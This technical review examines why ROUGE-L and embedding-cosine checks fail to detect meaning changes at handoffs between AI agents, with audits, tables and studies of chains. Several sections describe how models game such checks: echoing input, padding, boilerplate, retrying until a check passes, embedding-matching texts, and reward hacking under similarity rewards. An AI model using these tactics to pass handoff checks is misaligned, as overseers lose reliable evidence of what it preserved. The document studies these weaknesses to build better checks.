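The meaning can change while the score stays high, because reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully may replace nearly every word. The refund instruction still scored 0.96 on ROUGE-L after the word "not" was removed.

Jaccard overlap shows the imbalance clearly. It is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The reversed refund instruction shares 12 of 13 words with the upstream text, an overlap of 0.92, while the faithful paraphrase shares 3 of 24, or 0.13. Frias found the same pattern in short software and clinical instructions, where reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original and full restatements about 0.06. Frias attributes this to language itself, since negation modifies an existing sentence and a paraphrase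 needs new words.

A sentence that reverses the original's meaning can therefore share more of its wording than a faithful paraphrase does, and any score based mostly on wording will rate the reversal as the better copy. Embeddings are supposed to capture meaning, so they should do better than ROUGE-L here.

### A guard that never fired

Frias tested a drift guard from a working agent system, which is software that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. It embeds both texts and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that kept it, and it raised no alarm for any of them. One of the 56 replaced "Withhold" with "Administer" in the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and its cosine similarity to the original was 0.9608.

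The threshold was far too low, since all 56 harmful rewrites had a cosine of at least 0.83. A higher threshold would have helped little, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, within the range of the harmful ones. Frias measured how well a threshold separated the two groups with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones passed. A guard that flags nothing gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Even the best thresholds chosen in hindsight reached only 0.573 on one set of rewrites and 0.550 on the other.

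The guard did worst on weakened obligations and changed quantities. This table gives the AUROC for each kind of edit, and a value below 0.5 means that the harmful rewrites tended to have higher cosines than the faithful ones:

| Edit | Frias's own set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
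| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The 0.000 means that every weakened obligation had a higher cosine than every faithful rewrite in that set. The exact figures are rough because there were only five faithful rewrites, but the same two kinds of edit ranked lowest in both sets. Weakening also occurred in Sun and colleagues' vendor example, where a missing approval became a formality during the handoff.

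Frias also tested five thresholds that real software uses, from 0.30 to 0.95, with nine encoder configurations and two tasks. Balanced accuracy over the 90 combinations had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.700. At its default setting, LlamaIndex's answer checker accepted 43–85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. When two documents disagreed, LangChain's redundancy filter discarded one as a duplicate 20–90% of the time.

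Developers could have caught this with a simple test that compares two texts with similar wording but opposite decisions. Frias read the test suites of four such components and found no test of this kind.

### Why an unmatched test gives the wrong verdict

The usual test of whether embeddings detect negation is unfair to them because it relies on natural examples, in which reversed decisions keep most of the original wording and paraphrases keep little of it. If the reversals score higher than the paraphrases, the cause could be either the change in the decision or the difference in wording.

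Frias separated the two with a 2×2 design. Each original instruction gets four variants, which combine the same or the opposite decision with high or low word overlap. Here is the design applied to the refund example, with invented cosines in brackets:

| | Same decision | Opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap (11 of 14 words) | "Refund order 4417 in full but never contact the customer before Friday" (0.95) | "Refund order 4417 in full but always contact the customer before Friday" (0.92) |
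| Low overlap (3 of 24 words) | "Give the buyer all their money back for 4417 and stay silent until Friday" (0.75) | "Give the buyer all their money back for 4417 and phone ahead of Friday" (0.70) |

In each row, the faithful version has the higher cosine, so this imaginary encoder does detect the reversal. But an unmatched test would pair the high-overlap reversal (0.92) with the low-overlap paraphrase (0.75), making it look as if the encoder scores reversals above faithful versions.

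When Frias imitated an unmatched test with real encoders, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. With overlap held constant, the same encoders scored between 0.44 and 0.815. The two strongest, bge and mxbai, did even better, at 0.79–0.90, when separating complete reversals from paraphrases with equally high overlap, which is the comparison that matters most for a guard. The encoder in the deployed guard scored near chance in the matched test, at 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

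Frias made the same mistake at first. In an early comparison, restating an instruction moved its embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversing it did, in all 180 cases. This looked like a major finding until Frias noticed that the restatements also changed far more words. At equal word overlap, the reversal usually moved the embedding further, in 29 of 36 comparisons.

A good result on matched pairs doesn't mean the guard will work in practice, because agents don't match the overlap of their reversals and paraphrases. A real guard's task is much more like the unmatched test. The guard must also use one threshold for all pairs. In the invented example, no threshold gives a balanced accuracy above 0.75, even though the encoder ranks both rows correctly. A threshold of 0.94 catches both reversals but rejects the low-overlap paraphrase, while 0.72 passes both faithful versions but misses the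 high-overlap reversal. With the real encoders, the best thresholds for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by a median of 0.26.

The study is small, with 10 pairs per task in each cell of the design, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. One annotator labeled the pairs, one language model wrote them, and Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The failure of that system's guard is hard to dispute, since no harmful rewrite came near its threshold, but it is much less certain how often other guards fail in use.

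### Negation in other tests

Other researchers have found high scores for negated sentences too. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation the higher cosine similarity, and the ninth scored the two equally. For example, bge-base scored the paraphrase at 0.88 and the negation at 0.96.

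The headline is a worse case than most. When Cao repeated the comparison with hundreds of sentences from the STS Benchmark, the paraphrase beat the negation 77% of the time on average. That is much better than the encoders' near-total failure in Frias's unmatched test, probably because the benchmark's paraphrases keep more of the original wording. (The two polar bear headlines share half of their words.)

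Cao also found that negations scored about the same as pairs that people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8 for similarity, or roughly equivalent. A developer who sets a threshold low enough to accept loose paraphrases will therefore also accept many negations.

Long sentences make the problem worse, since one word is a smaller part of the text. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) edited a 44-word sentence from US federal regulations, which says that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may not be available" gave a cosine of 0.98 with the original, while the affirmative "may very well be available" gave 0.96. This is one example from one encoder, and "may" and "may not" can both be true. But the scores are what one would expect if cosine measured the amount of editing, since the negated version adds one word and the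 affirmative version adds two.

Newer encoders can still give nearly the same score to documents that support opposite claims. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite passages in documents so that they supported the opposite of a claim, producing about 63,000 pairs of documents. They then scored both versions against a search query. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58% of pairs, and a recent encoder from Jina did so in 56%. The two scores typically differed by 0.01 or less.

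The queries were general topics that don't have to favor either version, so an even split isn't necessarily an error. The tiny differences matter more, because a handoff check has to detect them. BM25, an old search formula based on shared words, scored the original higher in 84% of these pairs. It doesn't account for negation, so the edits presumably removed some of the words it counted.

### Changed numbers

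Negation may be a rare source of factual errors, even though it gets most of the attention. In *MOLDCAST*, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) collected real Wikipedia edits that changed whether a sentence supported a claim. In their test set, 61% of the edits changed a number, 21% changed a name and only 1% added or removed a negation. AI agents may make different errors from human editors, but a developer who tests a guard only by inserting "not" could miss most of the errors that matter.

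Banerjee and Usbeck also produced some of the best evidence in favor of cosine. They paraphrased each sentence by translating it into German and back, then compared the paraphrase with the versions before and after the edit. In almost 99% of cases, the paraphrase was closer to the version it came from. They count this as a failure because they wanted a search tool that finds contradictions, but a handoff check should rank the two versions this way.

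There are two reasons not to rely on it. The test included only paraphrases that preserved every number and name exactly, so the paraphrase always contained the right figure and the edited sentence usually didn't. The test also compared two candidates, while a check at a handoff between agents has only one downstream text to score.

Encoders do worse when the comparison depends on the meaning of a number. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on numerical details and found an average accuracy of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.50. On four-digit whole numbers, they did no better than guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 encoders, similarity scores followed how numbers are written more closely than their size. An agent that changes a $312 refund to $3120 may therefore lower the score less than one that changes it to $299, because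 3120 only adds a digit to 312, while 299 differs from it in every digit.

### Weakened obligations

Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to two Quebec statutes, such as replacing "doit" (must) with "peut" (may), multiplying an amount by ten or deleting a negation. The edited sentences kept almost all of their words, with an average overlap of 0.93. To compare measures with different scales, Baral calculated how much of each measure's working range an edit used up:

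margin = (score for identical texts − score for edited text) / (score for identical texts − score for unrelated text)

The encoder mE5-base averaged 1.000 for identical sentences, 0.975 for edited ones and 0.266 for unrelated ones. Reversing the law therefore lowered its average by 0.025, which is 0.034 of the 0.734 range between identical and unrelated sentences. This fraction, the margin, was between 0.022 and 0.039 for all seven embedding and BERTScore measures. It was 0.079 for plain word overlap, so the measures designed to capture meaning fell by a smaller share of their range than a count of shared words did.

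Baral assumed that each edit changed the legal meaning and didn't ask lawyers to confirm it. That assumption seems reasonable for edits involving "must" and "may". A bigger gap is that the test has no faithful paraphrases, so a measure could get a large margin just by being sensitive to every change, including harmless ones.

### Three repairs that failed

Frias tested each of three obvious repairs on the two sets of rewrites from the guard audit. A separate session with no access to Frias's texts or code had written one of the sets.

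| Repair | Measure | Frias's own set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger encoder (mxbai) | Balanced accuracy | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Correction for word overlap | Balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment model | AUROC | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The stronger encoder did well on matched pairs but failed on natural rewrites, where differences in wording affected its similarity scores more than reversals of meaning did.

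The correction for overlap was more promising. It combined cosine and Jaccard overlap, so the cosine needed to pass depended on how many words the texts shared. Frias had predicted that it would work. But the overlap between faithful rewrites and their originals ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in Frias's own set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the separately written set. A rule that treats high overlap as suspicious will presumably reject a faithful rewrite that keeps most of the wording. A team that tested the correction only on its own examples would have seen 0.750 and deployed a rule that performs at about chance.

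An entailment model reads two texts together and estimates whether one follows from the other. Frias's result for it looks inconsistent with Baral's, where the entailment model had a margin of 0.670, about seventeen times the best embedding's. The lack of paraphrases in Baral's test may explain the difference, because the model only had to respond to edits, while Frias's test required it to distinguish harmful rewrites from faithful ones. Baral's model also gave unexpectedly low scores to harmless cases, averaging just 0.78 for a sentence paired with itself. Baral acknowledges that the edits resemble the examples used to train entailment models. Neither result settles the matter, since the confidence interval for Frias's 0.533 runs from 0.36 to 0.71.

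Baral also tested an LLM judge, using a rubric that took off one point per error. Reversed clauses scored an average of 6.7 out of 10, because a reversal counted as one mistake. In a comparison of prompts, replacing the detailed rubric with a simple instruction raised the judge's margin from 0.42 to 0.69. A judge used at a handoff should therefore be able to fail the whole text for a single fatal error.

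### Encoders trained to notice negation

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, trained the encoder MPNet on examples written by GPT-3.5. For each ordinary sentence, GPT-3.5 wrote four negated versions and two hedged with words such as "probably". Training pushed the negated versions away from the original and pulled the hedged versions toward it.

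Training lowered the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39. On NevIR, which tests whether a system can match two contrasting queries to the right documents, the share of correct answers rose from 8% to 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. The average score on four negation tests rose from 32 to 54, but search quality fell from 43 to 36, a trade-off that Ralev and colleagues also found.

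The loss in search quality matters little at a handoff because the check already has both texts. A developer could use one encoder for search and another for checking. Cao's approach takes even less computation. It leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the numbers in each embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations. On a hard test that mixes negation with antonyms, 200 training examples raised average accuracy from 59% to 74%. The original embeddings remain available for other tasks.

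The hedging examples are a more serious problem. Truong and colleagues trained the encoder to treat "I will go to school" and "I will probably go to school" as close in meaning, which is sensible when the alternative is "I will not go to school". But a handoff that makes a firm instruction tentative loses important meaning, and this training could make that loss harder to detect. Frias's guard was already worst at detecting weakened obligations. Nobody seems to have tested whether Truong and colleagues' encoder does better or worse on them.

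Methods that compare the texts in more detail look more promising. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that reads the query and both documents together, got 74% on NevIR without special training. Ralev and colleagues trained a small network to read the full grid of cosines between the tokens of two texts, and it was much better than a single cosine at rejecting sentences with a small but important change. They suggest using ordinary embeddings to find candidates and a separate verifier to check them. Frias suggests something similar, but says a judge should have authority only over the kinds of error it has been shown to catch.

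### How to test a threshold

Frias advises developers to treat a cosine threshold as a check on wording, and not to rely on it alone when the decision must be preserved. Anyone who uses one should first test it on matched pairs, with the encoder and settings the system will use.

For a handoff, this means taking some real upstream texts and writing the four variants of each. The opposite decisions should include weakened obligations and changed amounts as well as negations. Comparing the faithful and harmful variants at the same level of overlap shows whether the encoder can distinguish them. If it can't, no threshold will separate them. Otherwise, the next step is to apply the planned threshold to all four variants together and count how many harmful ones pass and how many faithful ones fail. Frias has released software that runs this kind of audit offline with one command.

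Someone else should then write a second set of examples without seeing the first. The correction for overlap would have passed Frias's target of 0.70 on the original set, and its failure showed up only on the separately written examples.

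## Can the scores be raised without preserving anything?

Both scores can rise without any more context surviving. Two texts may happen to share words for reasons unrelated to the handoff, or the system may be designed to put the same text into every message. Training or repeated attempts may also favor whatever scores well. This kind of optimization is the most worrying cause, because an exact copy of the input scores highest on both measures.

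### Copying and boilerplate

An agent can also raise its ROUGE-L score by restating the task before starting on it, which is harder to notice than a complete echo of the input. Suppose an agent receives a 100-word request and writes a 50-word answer that shares 10 words with it in the same order. ROUGE-L is 20/150, or 0.13. If the agent quotes the whole request before giving the same answer, ROUGE-L rises to 200/250, or 0.80.

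Boilerplate raises the score even when the agent copies nothing. Take two 60-word texts with 10 words in common order, and add the same 40-word header to both:

without the header: 2 × 10 / (60 + 60) = 0.17

with the header: 2 × (10 + 40) / (100 + 100) = 0.50

With a 200-word header, which a template with formatting rules and a task description could easily reach, the score is 420/520, or 0.81.

Cosine similarity rises too. Suppose the encoder averages token vectors, and the average vectors of the header and the two bodies have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The cosine is 0 without the header. It rises to 40²/(40² + 60²), or 0.31, with the 40-word header and to 0.92 with the 200-word header. Dhrif's system, which pulls the agents' prompts toward each other, may inflate scores less visibly.

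### Overlap with passages the model never read

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) reports high overlap where no information had passed. One part of the system retrieved seven Wikipedia passages about a question, and another used them to write a paragraph-long answer. This resembles a handoff, although the parts were not agents.

"Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering" tested this by replacing the retrieved passages with random ones. The answers' ROUGE-L against human answers barely changed, falling from 0.244 to 0.242. Answers written from random passages also had a 51.2% word overlap with the passages the system should have received, compared with 52.3% for answers written from those passages. Almost all of the overlap therefore came from common words, the shared topic and what the model already knew, since at least 81% of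 the test questions had a close paraphrase in the training data. Developers could run the same control on a handoff by giving the second agent an unrelated upstream text and checking whether its output becomes less similar to the real upstream text.

On this task, copying the question five times scored 0.20, while RAG, a well-known system that writes answers from retrieved documents, scored 0.16. A random answer to a different question matched RAG's score. Krishna and colleagues' own system scored 0.24, while the longest human answers scored 0.21 against the other human answers. But when people compared the two, they preferred the human answers 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time.

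Padding can raise ROUGE-L when the references are paragraphs, as they were here, although repeating a sentence lowers it when the reference is as short as "1813". Under the formula for F, adding a word raises the expected score if the word's chance of extending the longest shared sequence is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.20, the chance must be above 10%, which it could easily be for another "the" or another mention of the topic.

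### Loops between two models

Similarity can also rise because a conversation has broken down. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (13 billion) took turns continuing each other's text. Each conversation began with one sentence from a source such as a novel or a news article. After that, each model saw only the other's latest output, of at most 50 tokens. The researchers ran 50 conversations of 25 turns, with one output from each model per turn. The models fell into repetition in 35 of the 50 conversations.

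One conversation began with train stations at night and turned into a list of errands. "I like to go to the local pharmacy" and "I like to go to the local bank" share seven of their eight words, so their ROUGE-L is 0.88. Instead of ROUGE-L, the study used cosine distance, Jaccard overlap and BLEU (a score based on shared runs of up to four words) to measure the distance between consecutive outputs. It also tracked changes in coherence, estimated from which words tend to occur together. Cosine distance gave the clearest signal, usually dropping sharply when the repetition began and then staying low.

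The researchers treated three low distances in a row as a sign of collapse. A handoff check that requires high cosine similarity would instead pass every step of the loop, and its scores would be highest after the conversation had stopped adding anything new.

Current agents probably get stuck much less often than 70% of the time. The 70% figure comes from base models, which learn to continue text but not to follow instructions, and these models had no task to finish. The 50-token limit may also have raised the figure, since it often cut sentences short.

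### What models learn when similarity is the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes texts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L as the score for news summaries. People then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
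|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human summaries | 0.355 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 0.391 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 0.369 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training with ROUGE-L as the reward produced the highest scores and the worst summaries. One article was about Jenson Button, a racing driver whose car failed before the start in Bahrain. The summary from this training trails off into fragments such as "In" and "And", and seems to credit Button with finishing ahead of a rival. Combining the two kinds of training made summaries more readable, but the resulting summary of this article still contains the false claim that Button was someone's teammate in "the 11 races in Bahrain".

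Modern language models rarely write such fragments, but a ROUGE-L reward can still make them worse. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang et al., 2025) rewarded Qwen2.5 models for matching reference answers to open-ended questions. In the larger model, which has 3 billion parameters, the share of repeated word pairs rose from 4.7% to 8.6%. Its answers also tended to be generic. When asked to categorize several AI technologies, it defined each one. GPT-4's average rating of the answers fell from 3.59 to 3.37 out of 5, but human raters slightly preferred the trained model, by 3.31 to 3.21. The repetition may have come partly from the references, since a model trained to imitate them directly repeated 8.3% of its word pairs.

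However, rewarding word overlap can work well. In *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), using BLEU as the reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6. A reward model trained on human preferences raised it to 45.9, and random rewards raised it only to 35.3. One annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's answers at least as good as those of the model trained with the reward model in 67.5% of comparisons, and a second annotator did so in 52.5%.

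Chang and colleagues started from base models, while Li and colleagues started from models that had already learned to follow instructions. The official instruction-trained version of Chang and colleagues' model scored 51.2, well above the BLEU-trained one. Matching references may therefore help a model that writes worse than the references but do little for one that already writes well.

Neither result shows that similarity is a safe reward for handoffs. In both studies the references were answers to the question, so a model that reproduced a good reference would have answered the question well. If the reference is the upstream text, a model can get the highest possible reward by repeating its input.

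Rewards based on embedding similarity have their own loopholes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese, rewarding cosine similarity between the embeddings of its output and a reference translation. Their encoder gave similar embeddings to texts with the same meaning in either language, so the model often mixed the two. Adding a simple rule that checked the script fixed this. With the rule, training also raised BLEU, which was not part of the reward, from 0.40 to 0.45, so the model did learn something about translation.

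In *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to write artificial medical abstracts that resembled real ones. When cosine similarity was the only reward, the artificial abstracts had an average cosine of 0.56 with the real ones, higher than the real abstracts' average with each other (0.54). But they were less useful as training data than abstracts written when the model was also rewarded for following its prompt. GPT-2 predicted the next token of real abstracts correctly 36.9% of the time after training on the similarity-only abstracts, compared with 38.3% for the others. Both figures beat the 33.0% for abstracts from the original model, so rewarding similarity alone still helped.

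A system can also optimize a score without training, by retrying until a handoff passes. If a bad handoff has a 10% chance of passing a check, at least one of five independent attempts will pass about 41% of the time. Several of Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues' checkpoints retry after a failure, so they could have this problem.

### Constructing a match

Researchers have constructed texts whose embeddings nearly match those of unrelated texts. One method starts with arbitrary words and replaces them one at a time, keeping each change that raises the cosine similarity to the target text. This is possible because an encoder represents every text with a fixed number of values, a few hundred or a few thousand, so texts with very different content can have almost the same embedding.

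Such attacks usually require access to the encoder or a large number of attempts. The resulting texts are often gibberish, and one built for a particular encoder may not work on another. An ordinary agent is therefore very unlikely to produce one by chance. Newer encoders may be harder to fool, but the attacks don't rely on a weakness found only in old ones. Xu and colleagues warn that encoders can give high scores to dissimilar documents, especially long ones. Their abstracts were related to the real ones, but the results show that training can raise a fairly recent encoder's scores while making the text less useful.

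### Defenses

Penalizing copying can discourage an agent from echoing its input word for word, but not from repeating it in other words. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) rewarded summaries for using new wording and still got ROUGE scores close to or above the best of the time. However, a handoff often needs exact wording, such as an order number or a ban on contacting a customer, and a penalty for copying could encourage an agent to turn "do not contact" into "try to avoid contacting".

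Length penalties discourage padding. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that described emotions learned to list many emotion words, because each extra word might match the reference and synonyms were not penalized. The researchers tried three length penalties, which multiply the reward by 0.17, 0.50 or 0.70 when an answer has 10 words and the reference has 5. At a handoff, all three would lower a specialist's score for adding necessary work but would not lower the score of an exact copy.

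Banning repetition is not enough to prevent summaries made of strung-together fragments. Paulus and colleagues' software already stopped any three-word sequence from appearing twice in a summary, but training the model with ROUGE-L as the reward still produced them.

Removing boilerplate before scoring works well when the software adds a fixed header. In the example above, it lowers the score from 0.50 back to 0.17. It works less well on stock phrases that agents write themselves, because the wording varies. It can also hide a real loss. If the header restricts a fact to the coordinator, a check that deletes headers can't detect that the restriction has disappeared.

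Another option is to score only the text that the downstream agent adds. An agent then can't raise its score by repeating its whole input or by quoting a 100-word request before its 50-word answer. But an agent that relays a message perfectly would score zero, and an invented refund would count as much as a real one. Added text is evidence that the agent did some work, but developers still need another way to check that the agent kept the original content.

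Combining ROUGE-L with cosine similarity doesn't stop copying or boilerplate, because copying and boilerplate raise both scores. The combined measures need to have different weaknesses. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) added rewards for including important information and for summaries that follow from the source, and this improved on using ROUGE alone. But if a system simply adds up its rewards, a model can raise one while lowering another. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), a model learning to translate into Chinese raised a score called TRank while lowering its score on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to a reference translation. It often did so by writing in the wrong language.

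A gate prevents this trade by requiring a minimum score on one measure before the other counts. Xu and colleagues gave a reward only if an LLM judge rated the text above 6 out of 10 for following the prompt. Still, a text can pass two tests independently. The leaderboard that Krishna and colleagues studied credited an answer only if the system had also retrieved the right document, but it didn't check whether the answer used that document.

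LLM judges and learned reward models can be gamed too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), an LLM compared a model's critiques with human ones. Rewarding recall led the model to write too many critiques, and rewarding the F-score led it to repeat identical ones. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training with a learned reward model lengthened the average answer from 194 words to 710. GPT-4 rated these answers 3.99 out of 5, the highest of any model they trained, but people rated them 2.55, below the untrained model's 3.21. A second automatic judge may therefore share the first one's bias.

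Scoring specific content may work better than scoring overall resemblance. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) uses a language model to extract points of content and style from a reference answer, then checks for them with fixed rules. This should make padding less effective, although an agent could presumably mention every required point and still get the decision wrong.

*SUMONE* (2026) goes further by testing what another model can recover from a summary. It hides blocks of an agent's history and has a second model reconstruct them with the summary's help. An LLM judge scores each reconstruction for recall and precision, and the reward is

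reward = average of (recall + precision) − λ × (summary length / maximum length)

where λ sets the cost of length. Copying the history would make reconstruction easy but incur a large length penalty, and boilerplate would add length without helping. The weakness is that every hidden block has equal weight. Losing the block that forbids contact with a customer costs no more than losing one full of pleasantries, so a developer would still have to mark which blocks the next agent can't do without.

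## Do scores at each step show what is lost over a whole chain?

Every handoff in a chain can score well while the chain as a whole loses what mattered in the first text. Comparing each text with the one before it shows how much one agent changed. Comparing it with the original shows how much has changed in total. Here are both comparisons for an invented chain in which four agents each drop two words from the refund instruction:

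| Text | ROUGE-L with previous text | ROUGE-L with original |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund order 4417 in full but do not contact the customer before Friday" | | |
| "Refund order 4417 in full but do not contact the customer" | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| "Refund order 4417 in full, do contact the customer" | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| "Refund order in full, do contact customer" | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| "Refund in full, contact customer" | 0.83 | 0.56 |

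Every handoff passes at a threshold of 0.8, but the last text lacks the order number and requires the contact that the first text prohibited. Comparing each text with the original would have flagged a problem at the third handoff, one step after the ban disappeared.

Real systems often compare neighboring texts. Dhrif's context score does this, even though Dhrif reports that performance falls sharply after 10 handoffs. Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues introduced their checkpoints because "small semantic distortions accumulate across transitions", but only the first checkpoint in a session uses the user's message. If the structured description of the problem omits one of the user's wishes, the later checkpoints cannot detect the omission.

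### How small changes add up

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and these angles can add up over a chain. A cosine of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of 45.6°. If two agents in a row turn the embedding by that much in the same direction, the total is 91.1°, and the cosine between the first and last texts is −0.02. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to only 18.2°, but five such steps in the same direction also total about 91°, which gives a cosine near 0.

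That is the worst case for these step counts. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so each agent may instead change the text in a fresh direction, at right angles to everything before it. If all embeddings have length 1 and c is the cosine at each step, then

new embedding = c × previous embedding + √(1 − c²) × fresh direction

The fresh direction has a cosine of 0 with the original, so only the first term contributes, and each step multiplies the similarity to the original by c. After ten steps with c = 0.95, the similarity is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

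Changes can also cancel out. If one agent undoes another's edit, the cosine with the original returns to 1.00. Ten steps at 0.95 are therefore compatible with any final cosine from −1 to 1. (Real encoders rarely use that whole range.)

The matching argument for ROUGE-L uses a distance between two texts of m and n words:

d = m + n − 2 × LCS

Chains with the same ROUGE-L score at every step can lose very different amounts overall. ROUGE-L equals 1 − d/(m + n), where m and n are the two texts' word counts and d, the distance between them, is the smallest number of words that someone would have to delete and insert to turn one into the other. The distance from the first text to the last is at most the sum of the distances at each step, and can equal it. Suppose every text has 100 words and each agent replaces 10 of them with new ones. Each step then has a distance of 20 and a ROUGE-L of 0.90.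 After ten steps, ROUGE-L between the first and last texts is 0 if each agent replaces words that its predecessors left alone, and about 0.35 if the agents pick words at random. If they all replace the same 10 words, it stays at 0.90 however long the chain is.

A single early mistake is even harder to see, because later agents may copy it perfectly. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had a small language model pass a list of twelve facts through six handoffs. After the third handoff, Zeng replaced a task owner's name with a wrong one. The wrong name remained at the end in 83–100% of chains, depending on the message format. In those chains, comparing each later agent's output with its own input would have shown no change in the name.

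*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proves that distortion grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially, if contexts are bounded, tools are stable and the system periodically verifies its information. Proportional growth can still be large, since the angles above grew that way and reached a right angle after five steps.

### Do real changes accumulate or cancel out?

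Scores at each step may not show how much is lost over a whole chain, because later changes can cancel out earlier ones. In *ConvoDrift* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a short text, such as an email or a tweet, and revised it five times at a simulated user's request. The average cosine similarity was 0.90 between neighboring versions and 0.85 between the first and last. If each revision had changed the text in a new direction, the final figure would have been about 0.59, so many of the changes must have canceled out. One likely reason is that the model could see the whole conversation, including the first version, whenever it revised. An agent that receives only the latest text can't use the first version to correct earlier changes.

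Repeatedly rewritten texts can keep returning to similar wording. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that paraphrased texts 15 times in a row. Each new paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier, so the texts alternated between two clusters of wordings. In this case, comparing each version only with the one before it would exaggerate the total change.

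Deng, Ye and Xie (2026) found the opposite pattern in *HawkesLLM*, where texts stayed close to their immediate context but moved far from the start of the chain. Their agents played different kinds of news outlet and wrote about NASA's Artemis II mission, using up to three earlier items as context. On average, a new item had a cosine similarity of about 0.82 with that context but only 0.55 with the item that started the chain. This drift isn't necessarily loss, because the prompt asked for new items and allowed "natural semantic drift".

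The agents' task affects where a chain ends up. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 agents that rephrased a text, continued it or took inspiration from it. They measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and fitted a line to predict the final value from the initial one:

final value = intercept + slope × initial value

A slope near 0 means that texts end up alike wherever they started. Open-ended tasks pulled texts toward a common end point more strongly than rephrasing did. Texts late in the chain often had significantly different properties from texts after one step, so testing only one handoff would have been misleading. No general formula converts step scores into a score for the whole chain.

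### A hundred rounds of translation

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025) compared every text in its translation chains with the original. The study used 150 documents of 100–200 words from each of three sources (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news). Models translated each document from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two small models from 2023–2024.

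In one chain through Thai, the original sentence was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the story was nearly intact. By round 10, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a falling rock. By round 50, the bus was receiving compensation instead, and there had been an explosion. By round 100, a small car had replaced the bus.

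ROUGE-L scores can be misleading when the reference is a nearby step in the chain rather than the original. Of these published sentences, the one from round 100 scores 0.66 against the one from round 50, but only 0.15 against the original. The low score alone doesn't show that meaning was lost, since the faithful paraphrase in the refund example also scored 0.15.

Mohamed and colleagues therefore used two kinds of measure. The first compared texts, using BERTScore and four scores based on shared words or characters, including ROUGE-1. The second, FActScore, splits the new text into single facts and has a language model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each one against the original. On the news articles, FActScore fell much faster through Thai than through French:

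| Model | Average fall per round, French | Average fall per round, Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.007 | 0.038 |

These figures can't be simple averages over 100 rounds, because a score that starts at 1 can't fall by an average of more than 0.01 per round over that many rounds. They are better read as a comparison, in which Thai was roughly five times as damaging as French. In the most complex chains, which passed through four languages in every round, FActScore was down to 0.05 after 10 rounds and 0.04 after 100, so almost all the damage came in the first 10 rounds.

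In the translation chains, text comparison scores and factual accuracy both declined over the rounds, and both were higher for French, German and Dutch than for the languages that don't use the Latin script. The two measures diverged somewhat when the models rephrased English texts. Text comparison scores fell rapidly, while factual accuracy declined more steadily and was still falling at round 100. This is to be expected, because a model that rephrases is supposed to change the wording immediately, but it can introduce factual mistakes in any round.

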